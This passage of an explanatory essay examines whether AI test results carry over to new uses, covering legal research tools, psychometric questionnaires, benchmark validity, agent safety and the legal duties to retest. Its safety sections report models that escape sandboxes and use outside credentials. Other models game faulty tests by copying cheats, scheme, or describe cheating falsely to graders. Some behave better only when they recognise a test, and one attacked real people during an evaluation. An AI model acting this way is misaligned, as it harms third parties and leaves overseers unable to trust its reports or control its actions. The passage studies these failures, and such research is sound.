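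### Legal tools that promised no hallucinations

Companies selling legal research tools based their claims that the tools were free of hallucination on the tools' connection to trusted databases, not on a test. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the companies had published clear evidence for such claims.

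Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the main test, so that they couldn't later pick the ones that made the products look bad. They put the questions to three products and GPT-4, then checked every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly cited a source as support for a statement. The three products hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so the companies were right that database access helps, but they greatly overstated how much.

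The promise about citations also covered less than a customer might think, because a citation can link to a real case that contradicts the answer. In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited a real case as finding a ban on running a grocery store potentially unenforceable, when the court had in fact reversed that finding. A test that only checked whether the cited cases existed would have marked this citation as correct.

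Even the overall hallucination rate can mislead a buyer. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on just over one question in six. But Lexis+ AI gave incomplete answers to 18% of the questions, and Ask Practical Law AI to 62%. Excluding incomplete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's.

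The rates also depend on the mix of questions. About a third concerned recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions, and about a tenth contained a deliberate mistake. A firm whose lawyers mostly ask other kinds of questions would see a different rate. The study didn't measure how many errors a lawyer would miss in review, so it can't show how often a finished memo would be wrong.

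The study appeared in a law journal in 2025, but the researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the researchers appear to have tested older versions of the products. LexisNexis released a second version soon after they tested its first. The 17% is good evidence that a sensible design doesn't guarantee a result, but it doesn't reliably show how often the current products fail.

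### Questionnaires that agree only with each other

Researchers also give language models psychological questionnaires, hoping that a few dozen multiple-choice answers will predict how a model treats people. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tried this with 17 models and three questionnaires that measure sexism, racism and moral values in humans.

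The scores correlated with each other much as psychologists would expect from studies of people. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. Respect for authority went with a protective, condescending kind of sexism (0.43), and concern for fairness went with less hostility towards women (−0.37). Testers often use this sort of evidence to support a new questionnaire, but it is weaker than it looks because, with only 17 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.47 runs from about 0 to 0.78.

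The researchers then gave the models three ordinary tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to a new city, and advising on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour on these tasks. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with better questionnaire scores tended to behave worse on the tasks.

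The result for sexism may be partly due to the narrow range of scores. The models' average scores for sexist language in the letters lay between 1.42 and 1.75, and a single model's score often varied by 0.05 to 0.1 from run to run. When subjects differ so little, it is hard to predict their order even with a good questionnaire, as in the hiring studies that covered only people who already had the job.

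That can't explain the result for racism, where the models' scores ranged from 0.01 to 3.21. Larger models generally scored lower on the racism questionnaire but recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white people more often. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the measured gap rose from 0.86 in the smallest model to 3.21 in the largest. One possible reason is that small models contain too little information about a city's neighbourhoods to direct anybody to the richer ones. Jung and colleagues suggest another reason, that a blunt question about women or Black people triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't.

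The problem could be that the questionnaires were written for humans. To test this, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about things language models do, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers were very consistent. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same traits.

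The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings was 0.09. It was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, but the interval included zero. The models' answers about wordiness also hardly predicted how many words they wrote (0.12). For caution, which matters in safety testing, the correlation was −0.14, although people agreed fairly well about which models were cautious. In Kane's terms, there was excellent evidence for generalization but almost none for extrapolation.

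Contreras also had language models rate the replies. For one trait, roughly how helpful and adaptable a model is, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with these automatic ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ones. A company that checked its questionnaire only against automatic ratings would have concluded that it worked.

Tests closer to the behaviour of interest may predict it better. *AuAu* (2026), a study of authoritarian leanings in language models, found that results from a test of behaviour in artificial contexts correlated at 0.56 with more realistic behaviour. With only 14 models, the uncertainty interval ran from −0.05 to 0.86, so the result is promising but inconclusive.

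### What does carry over

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is the best reason to expect test scores to predict something about real work. Psychologists found the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests and summarised it with a *general factor*, a single number that accounts for much of the correlation between tests. If language models have something similar, a high exam score is at least some evidence of how well a model will do work it hasn't been tested on.

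Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor mostly seemed to be a proxy for model size. Shoe size predicts reading scores very well among children aged 5 to 15, because both increase with age, but it doesn't help identify the better reader of two ten-year-olds. Similarly, the factor wouldn't help a buyer choose between two models of similar size. It would help mainly with choices that are already easy, such as between a very large model and a very small one.

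Kearns then built a model in which a language model's size affects its abilities, and those abilities affect its benchmark scores, with some measurement error. This model predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis more accurately than an existing method adapted from scaling laws, which are formulas relating performance to size. So some ability beyond size seems to carry over, at least from one benchmark to another.

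A second method measures the new task as well as the model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field, or understanding what another person believes. A question scores 0 if it doesn't need the ability and 5 or more if it needs a great deal of it. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The researchers then worked out what level of each demand 15 models could each handle.

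Suppose a model's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question requires level 4 of the second ability and the model is only at level 2. Comparing levels this way also explains why the model would fail, which an average score can't do.

To forecast results, the researchers trained a program on the demands of old questions and whether each model had answered them correctly, then tested it on tasks and benchmarks it hadn't seen. An online review, *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, compares the program with a language model trained to make the same forecasts from the text of the questions. On unfamiliar material, the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate was 2.2 percentage points for the program and 7.5 for the language model. But the program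 was only slightly better at predicting which questions a model would get right. Zhou and colleagues published the final version of the work in *Nature* in April 2026.

Forecasts of whether a model will answer correctly can be well calibrated without identifying which answers are wrong. If a model gets 70% of questions right, someone who predicts a 70% chance every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. A hospital could use well-calibrated forecasts to estimate how many drafts its doctors will have to correct, but to let some drafts go out unchecked, it would need to know which ones don't need correcting.

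The logic resembles that of synthetic validity, which also assumes that a component means the same thing wherever it occurs. But in synthetic validity, strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. In the example above, a single unmet demand is enough to predict failure, just as one wrong dose is enough to spoil a discharge letter.

Zhou and colleagues also have a scale for volume, because a long task can be hard even when every part is easy. A model that gets each of ten facts right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

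The evidence so far shows that demand ratings can predict a model's success on new benchmarks, but not yet that they can predict its success at work. Zhou and colleagues treat better benchmark testing as a step towards realistic testing with users. Their scales rate a question as written, so one of Bean and colleagues' scenarios would get the same ratings whether the model received all of it or only half of it from a worried patient.

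### How long a result stays current

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. In October 2025, the best agent's work was at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5% of projects. Models were already passing professional exams by then, so their exam results were a poor predictor of how much freelance work they could do.

That figure describes the agents of October 2025 and can't be used to judge newer ones. The error rates in the medical and legal studies have the same limitation, since they come from models more than two years old. The studies' explanations for those errors are less tied to the models tested, because people may still leave out symptoms however good the model is, and a real citation can still fail to support a claim.

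The index is much closer to real work than an exam is, but for anyone who wants an agent to do other work, it is still an evaluation of a different use. A hospital can't infer from an agent's score on freelance projects how many of the discharge letters the agent writes would be safe to send.

### Does a claim about reasoning need a theory of reasoning?

A test score may fail to predict performance at work because the test measured the wrong thing, or because it measured the right thing but the work also required something else. Researchers disagree about how much theory they need to tell these two explanations apart.

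The review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues suggests that most benchmarks have very little evidence of validity. Of the 445 articles it covered, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". About half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately.

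The reviewers give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition for school students that uses convenient numbers because calculators aren't allowed. Language models find arithmetic harder with larger numbers, so a high AIME score wouldn't predict how well a model handles a company's accounts.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should write down a theory of an attribute before building a benchmark for it, then check whether models' scores fit the theory. The theory would be a *nomological network*, a set of predictions about how the attribute relates to other attributes and to things we can observe. Cronbach and Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. A network for reasoning might include the predictions that reasoning involves completing sequences, drawing logical conclusions and planning,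 and that good reasoners usually have good working memories.

Freiesleben's main reason is that people who hear that a model can reason will expect of it what they expect of a person who reasons well. If the benchmark supports only a narrower claim, they will trust the model with work it can't do. Freiesleben thinks Kane's method offers too little help because it examines the inferences people draw from a score but does little to explain what reasoning is. Borsboom and colleagues' alternative demands too much, since it requires showing that reasoning exists inside the model and causes its scores. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by using words like "personality" only for patterns in a model's output.

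Reynolds replies that an evaluator can check whether a result supports a particular use without first deciding what reasoning is. Suppose a model answers every question correctly on a test that supplies the relevant legal texts. This fits the claim that it reasons well about law, but it equally fits the claim that it answers legal questions correctly when given the right text. More questions of the same kind won't settle which claim is right, because both imply that the model will answer them correctly. To settle it, the evaluator needs a test in which the model has to find the law itself.

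Reynolds accepts that anyone who claims a model can reason needs separate support for this. Even that support wouldn't show that the model still performs well once it has a search tool, or that lawyers will catch its mistakes.

The medical study supports Reynolds. The models probably did have the medical knowledge that MedQA is meant to test, since they named the right conditions when given the whole scenario. Watching patients use the models revealed that the patients left out symptoms and ignored good suggestions, and a better theory of medical knowledge wouldn't have shown this.

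Freiesleben's case is stronger when someone wants to make a broad claim from many tests. People could easily have mistaken Kearns's dominant factor for general intelligence if nobody had asked what else might make all the scores rise together. Jung and colleagues' questionnaire scores fitted the theory well as long as the researchers compared them only with each other, which also shows why a network has to include behaviour.

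A buyer with one job in mind can usually ignore the theory and test the model on that job. A developer who advertises a model as good at reasoning needs the theory, because customers will use that claim to decide which jobs to try.

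## Does a safety result still hold when the model becomes an agent or is modified?

Suppose the hospital turns the model that drafts its discharge letters into an *agent*, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks. It can now search records, book appointments and send letters. The developer had tested the model's safety in conversations, where the worst it could do was write something harmful.

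Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the company's tests of the new model, shows how much safety results can differ between standard tests and agent tests. Opus 5.5 did about as well as its predecessor in Anthropic's standard harmlessness tests, but as an agent it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model compared. The agent tests left out some safeguards that Anthropic's products include, so the products may refuse more often.

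Unlike tests of skill, many safety tests measure what a model tends to do, which can change with the model's surroundings even when its skills stay the same.

### Tools and surrounding software

Engineers call the software around a model its *scaffold*, which includes the prompt, memory, search tools and interface. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that tests of a bare model can't support safety claims about the system built around it. Like Reynolds, they treat the two as different objects. They imagine two clinics that use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines first. The two systems behave differently, and no test of the bare model could reveal the difference.

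The researchers also audited 16 benchmarks to see which parts of an interaction they score. None scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions. Only one gave even partial credit for letting users steer how the model reaches an answer. The coding rules were strict, and the researchers acknowledge that a different list of desirable features would have produced a different audit.

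They then tried four prompts on three models and had two coders score 180 transcripts without knowing which prompt had produced each one. One prompt told the model to state its assumptions and uncertainty and to suggest ways of checking the answer. On vague requests, this prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for helping users check answers from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every prompt. Llama 4 Scout's score changed only a little and was highest with the plain prompt.

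If a hospital using Claude reports that this prompt made its letters easier to check, a hospital using GPT-4o can't expect the same improvement. Evaluators also can't test models and scaffolds separately and add up the results. But the experiment was small, with 12 vague requests for each model and prompt. It also varied only the prompt, so it doesn't show what happens when a model gains tools.

Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that tests of bare models make it easier to compare developers. They propose testing every model in the same few scaffolds, which would keep the comparison fair. A hospital that uses its own scaffold would still have to test the model in it.

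Changes to the scaffold can also make a model safer. Operators often run agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agents can reach. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where reaching something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, made models reach outside less often, in the best case at about 4% of the original rate.

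### Further training

A hospital might train its model further on old letters, expecting to change only how the model writes. The best-known evidence that narrow training can have much wider effects comes from *Emergent Misalignment* by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code.

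The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. The researchers had chosen the questions, so 20% isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use. The effect disappeared when they trained on the same flawed code but had the user ask for it for a security class. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions, which someone checking the training set for forbidden topics would miss.

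The retrained model still refused most requests that were plainly harmful, so a hospital that repeated only a refusal test after training might conclude that nothing had changed.

Safety training can also affect how people should interpret test results. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which trained models not to scheme, or pursue hidden aims. The models took fewer covert actions afterwards, but they also became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

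### A new version

Bad safety results can also go out of date when a model is updated. In November 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported Anthropic's results from another weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 had used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. A buyer who applied the older result to the newer model would have overestimated the rate about twelvefold.

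A new model version can do better on some safety tests and worse on others. Anthropic found that, in long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. An overall safety score could have stayed the same despite these changes.

The rate also depends on what the testers count. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models. This will worry somebody who wants an agent to stay inside, but may reassure somebody who cares mainly about what it does once outside. A claim that a new version "escapes less" needs to specify whether it refers to leaving the sandbox or to misbehaving outside it.

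A new version of a model can even undermine the scoring of a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests that tempt models to cheat on a task. (Fable is the version of Mythos that Anthropic sells to everyone, with stricter safeguards.) The automatic graders correctly marked some of Fable 5.2's work as cheating, but they at first seemed to be wrong because the model had falsely described the work as innocent. A tester who trusted that description would have changed the grader by mistake.

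### Work alongside other agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied only what other agents had done, keeping the model and the rule it had to follow the same. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

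Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, which showed whether each submission was accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too.

The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and this sentence had its own effect. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. The fairest comparison is therefore with team members whose record contained only honest work, of whom 4% cheated.

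The size of the effect varied between models. In one experiment, the record contained either no accepted cheats, one or three.

| OpenAI model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

A buyer choosing by the first column would pick gpt-4.1, but it cheated more than gpt-5.6-terra once the models could see even one cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But in another study Vaid mentions, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so we shouldn't conclude that Claude models in general resist bad examples.

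Having an AI reviewer check each piece of work kept almost all the bad code from being accepted but didn't return the agents to how they had behaved alone. The reviewer Vaid added approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat, which the reviewer had nearly always rejected.

The effect faded in some conditions. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but no agent cheated on the second.

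All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the 94% figure is a poor forecast for agents that draft letters. But it is good evidence that a low rate of cheating among single agents doesn't show how a team will behave. If the hospital lets several agents read each other's accepted letters, and one agent gets a letter approved after leaving out an awkward test result, the others could start doing the same.

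### When the model recognises the test

These four changes all involve moving a model from an old use to a new one. But if a model can detect that it is being tested, a good result may not hold even for the original use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. In 1,000 test runs, that would leave about 40 in which it didn't raise the possibility. Even if it misbehaved in none of them, its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. The model may also have recognised the test in some of those 40 runs without saying so.

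A model may recognize that it is being tested without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work in which Anthropic looked inside a model for signs of such recognition. It found them in about 26% of problems in one coding benchmark and 16% in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to take part.

Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. What matters is the difference between the two settings, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call the evaluation differential:

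evaluation differential = rate in tests − rate in ordinary use

Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer accepts a rate of up to 10%. If other evidence implies a differential of −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%, and the model exceeds a limit it appeared to meet.

Running more tests doesn't show how a model behaves in ordinary use, just as grading more letters from the heart ward doesn't show how it does in psychiatry. Adding runs that resemble ordinary use isn't enough if the tester reports only an average. With equal numbers of test-like and ordinary runs, a model that behaves well in every test-like run and badly in every ordinary one scores 50%, the same as a model that behaves well half the time in both.

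In one task, peralice added a line telling the model that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick study of one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, evidence that being told about the test hardly affects one version of a model doesn't carry over to the next version.

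*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes a related complaint about Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. Awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, so a reader can't tell how far to adjust the other results.

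This makes the fall from 39% to 3.1% hard to interpret. Mythos 5.2 may have learned to always stay inside its sandbox, or to do so only when the sandbox looks like a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behave better because of better training or because they are aware of tests.

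A security incident in July 2026 suggests that models don't always behave better when they know they are being tested, so a bad test result doesn't necessarily mean they would behave at least as badly in real use. During an AISI test of hacking skills, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

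Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. The incident supports this advice, since a model that wrongly decides its targets are simulated can do real damage. Good behaviour deserves less trust when the model recognised the test, because it may have behaved well only for that reason.

### What still holds

Some safety claims hold even if the test was not typical of ordinary use. If a model attacked a stranger's computer in a test, then it can do so. This claim applies only to the version tested, under the test's conditions, and doesn't show how often the model would do so in ordinary use.

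A rate measured in a test can also serve as an upper limit for ordinary use if the test made bad behaviour more likely. A weakened sandbox with something tempting outside should do that, but the model's recognition of the test may have lowered the rate. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so it isn't safe to treat 3.1% as a maximum for Mythos 5.2, even in properly secured sandboxes with the same tools and kinds of task.

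Evidence that a model lacks a skill is the most useful kind to carry over to a new use, because a model that can't do something won't do it in any setting, whatever its tendencies. Developers rely heavily on such evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, starting with the claim that they probably lack strong covert capabilities.

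The inference depends first on whether the testers tried hard enough to bring the skill out. A model may refuse a task that it can do, so Anthropic tested a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to measure how well the model could run an influence campaign. A model might also hide a skill if it recognises the test. The *Risk Report* lists among the limits of its argument that the model may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

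Testers also need to know which model they tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. If Mythos, which has looser safeguards, lacks a skill, Fable lacks it too, given the same tools. But Fable may fail a test only because its safeguards blocked the request, so its failure doesn't show that Mythos lacks the skill. According to Pogorelec, when Fable's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A low score for Fable could therefore partly reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

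Tools, training or teammates may supply an ability that a model lacked when it was tested. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific projects. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often made errors of judgement. But the teams also had trouble with the product and its tools, which the model didn't necessarily cause, so better software around the same model might have produced better reports.

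Finally, it matters how far the model falls short. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5, after finding that the model hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses behind the first judgement. Retesting the weaknesses that a finding of inability depends on is a sensible way to reuse that finding.

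By November the gap appeared to be narrowing. Graders estimated that the teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to produce their reports without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is still below the threshold, but doubts that this method will give advance warning of the model that crosses it. A finding that a model is far below the threshold probably still holds after a minor update or the addition of a search tool, but a finding that it is just below should be checked again after either change.

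## Who has to test a model again before a new use?

Someone has to notice that an old test result no longer applies to how a model is being used, and pay for a new test. The hospital and the developer might each assume that the other will do this.

Legal testing requirements often depend on a product's *intended use*. The maker states what the product is for and has to supply evidence for that purpose only. The rules for other uses vary a good deal. Under the EU's AI Act, someone who puts a system to a new use can legally become its maker. Under US medical device law, a manufacturer needs new permission for a new use, but a doctor usually doesn't. In US hiring, the employer has had to answer for each use of a test, whoever wrote it, though the federal government is now trying to withdraw the rules that spell this out.

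### A new purpose can make a new provider

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most duties on the *provider*, roughly the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. The provider sets the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. Advertising counts toward that purpose as well as the manual, so a company that promotes a chatbot for screening job applicants can't avoid the duties for that use by leaving hiring out of the instructions.

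The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and lending. Mukundan and colleagues point out that these duties cover a provider's assumptions about what its data measure. A provider that treated past spending as a measure of illness, as in the health-cost algorithm, would have to examine that assumption.

Under Article 25 of the Act, another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a firm buys a general chatbot and uses it to rank job applicants. The model hasn't changed, but the firm is now the provider of a high-risk system and has to show that the system meets the requirements. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't plan for it and it either affects compliance or changes the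 purpose, so a provider can cover some updates in advance.

The original provider must then give the new one the information and technical access it needs. But it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception protects developers from having to support uses they ruled out. It also means that one sentence in the terms of sale can leave the firm having to test the chatbot without the developer's documentation. The firm could still try the chatbot on old applications, but it might never learn whether similar ones were in the training data.

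The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, before those for high-risk systems. Under European Commission guidelines published that year, a company that trains such a model further becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

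A hospital that trained a model on its old letters would fall far below that threshold, so the size of the change wouldn't trigger any duties, though the hospital's use of the model might. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much of the old evidence still holds, as GPT-4o's brief training on flawed code showed.

### The same device for another disease

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device against the use its manufacturer intends. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The program agreed closely with ophthalmologists in a study of existing images, and the disease has visible signs. Mukundan and colleagues consider this good evidence that the program can detect the disease. They would want more evidence before a clinic used it to decide whom to refer or treat,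 because the clinic's photographs may be worse and its patients may be different.

If the manufacturer wanted to sell the same program for finding glaucoma, that would be a major change to the intended use, and it would need to apply to the FDA again. For smaller changes it can use a *predetermined change control plan*, in which it describes in advance what it expects to change, how it will test each change and what result would be good enough. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes that follow it don't need a new application, and the manufacturer can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results. But such plans are meant for improvements within the existing use, such as retraining on images from a new camera, so they wouldn't cover adding glaucoma.

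Doctors have much more freedom. US law generally lets them use a legally marketed device for an unapproved purpose when treating their own patients, without first submitting evidence to any agency. This is reasonable because a doctor may have a patient whose condition no approved device covers, and can monitor the patient and stop using the device if necessary.

The reasons are weaker for software that a hospital runs on everyone. If a hospital set the eye program to look for glaucoma in every photograph it took, one off-label decision would affect thousands of patients, without a doctor considering whether the program suited each of them. Patients whose glaucoma the program missed might not come back for years, so the hospital wouldn't quickly learn of its mistake.

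### When an employer borrows a study

The US rules for hiring are the most detailed of the three on what a user can borrow. Four federal agencies issued them as the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, which appear in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

The Guidelines apply when a test has an *adverse impact*, meaning it holds back members of one race, sex or ethnic group. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If 60% of white applicants pass a test and 42% of Black applicants do, the ratio is 0.7, and the employer normally has to validate the test, remove the difference or find another legal justification. If there is no adverse impact, the employer doesn't need a validity study and could even choose applicants at random. The Guidelines exist to prevent discrimination,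 so they require evidence of validity only as a defence.

When they do apply, an employer has to validate a test for each purpose. Evidence that supports a pass mark may be too weak to support ranking applicants if ranking has a greater adverse impact. An employer can test applicants for a more senior job than the one they are applying for only if most of those hired who stay will probably reach that job within a reasonable time, seldom more than five years.

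The airline that wanted to borrow a bank's study of telephone staff would therefore have to check more than whether the two jobs involve the same work. The bank's study would have to meet the technical standards and examine whether the test is fair to each group that makes up a significant part of the airline's own labour market. If the bank studied few Hispanic workers and the airline hires in Miami, the study may fall short, although the airline may use the test for the time being if it can't feasibly run its own fairness study. The airline also can't rely on the study if another difference is likely to change how well the test works. Giving new staff three days of training, when the bank gives them three months, could be such a difference.

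A test's reputation, name or popularity doesn't count as evidence, and neither do the seller's credentials or customer testimonials. Publishers have a professional obligation to supply evidence, but the employer is responsible for complying, even if it hires through an agency. The employer therefore needs to make sure before buying a test that the publisher will provide the evidence.

Small employers can struggle to meet these standards. A test generally counts as related to performance if the correlation is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. If the true correlation is 0.25 and a company studies 75 workers, it has only about a 58% chance of getting a significant result, so roughly four in ten such companies would fail to show that their test was useful. The Guidelines partly allow for this by encouraging employers to run studies together and by placing the duty to study fairness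 mainly on test developers and on employers with many people in the same job.

They also let an employer use a test before the evidence for it is complete, if the employer already has substantial evidence and is running a study to supply the rest. If the study doesn't show that the test is valid, the employer can't cite this permission as a defence. The pandemic ventilator plans could have included a similar rule.

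| | EU AI Act | US medical devices | US hiring, under the Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What calls for new evidence | A new purpose that makes a system high-risk, or a substantial modification | A major change in the manufacturer's intended use | A use of the test that has an adverse impact |
| Who must supply it | Whoever made the change | The manufacturer, but not a doctor treating a patient | The employer |
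| Help from earlier work | The original provider's records, unless it ruled out high-risk uses | An authorised plan, for changes within the same use | Another employer's study, if the jobs and other conditions match |

### The Justice Department's objection

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, that the Guidelines are unlawful. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.

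The main argument is that if employers can be liable for unequal results without intending to discriminate, they will make decisions by race to avoid being sued. The office's example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The department could have kept the results and risked a lawsuit, but it threw them out because of the race of those who had passed. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination.

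To avoid that pressure, the office would use unequal results only to detect probable intentional discrimination. Selection methods such as aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks would be presumed relevant to the job, and only those with "no plausible job-relatedness" could make an employer liable. The person suing would have to prove that a specific practice caused the difference in results, and that an alternative would work equally well and produce a smaller difference.

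This changes who has to produce evidence for a new use. In *Griggs* the employer had to, but the office reads that case as one with a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. On this reading, an employer that reused one job's test for another job could rely on the presumption unless someone showed that the link was implausible.

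Plausibility is a low standard for a new use. Mukundan and colleagues' hypothetical employer, which takes a forecast of a short stay as a sign of poor diligence, would probably meet that standard. The studies of the federal aptitude test partly support a presumption in favour of cognitive tests, but not of every kind of test, and they don't show that the prediction is strong enough to justify any particular use.

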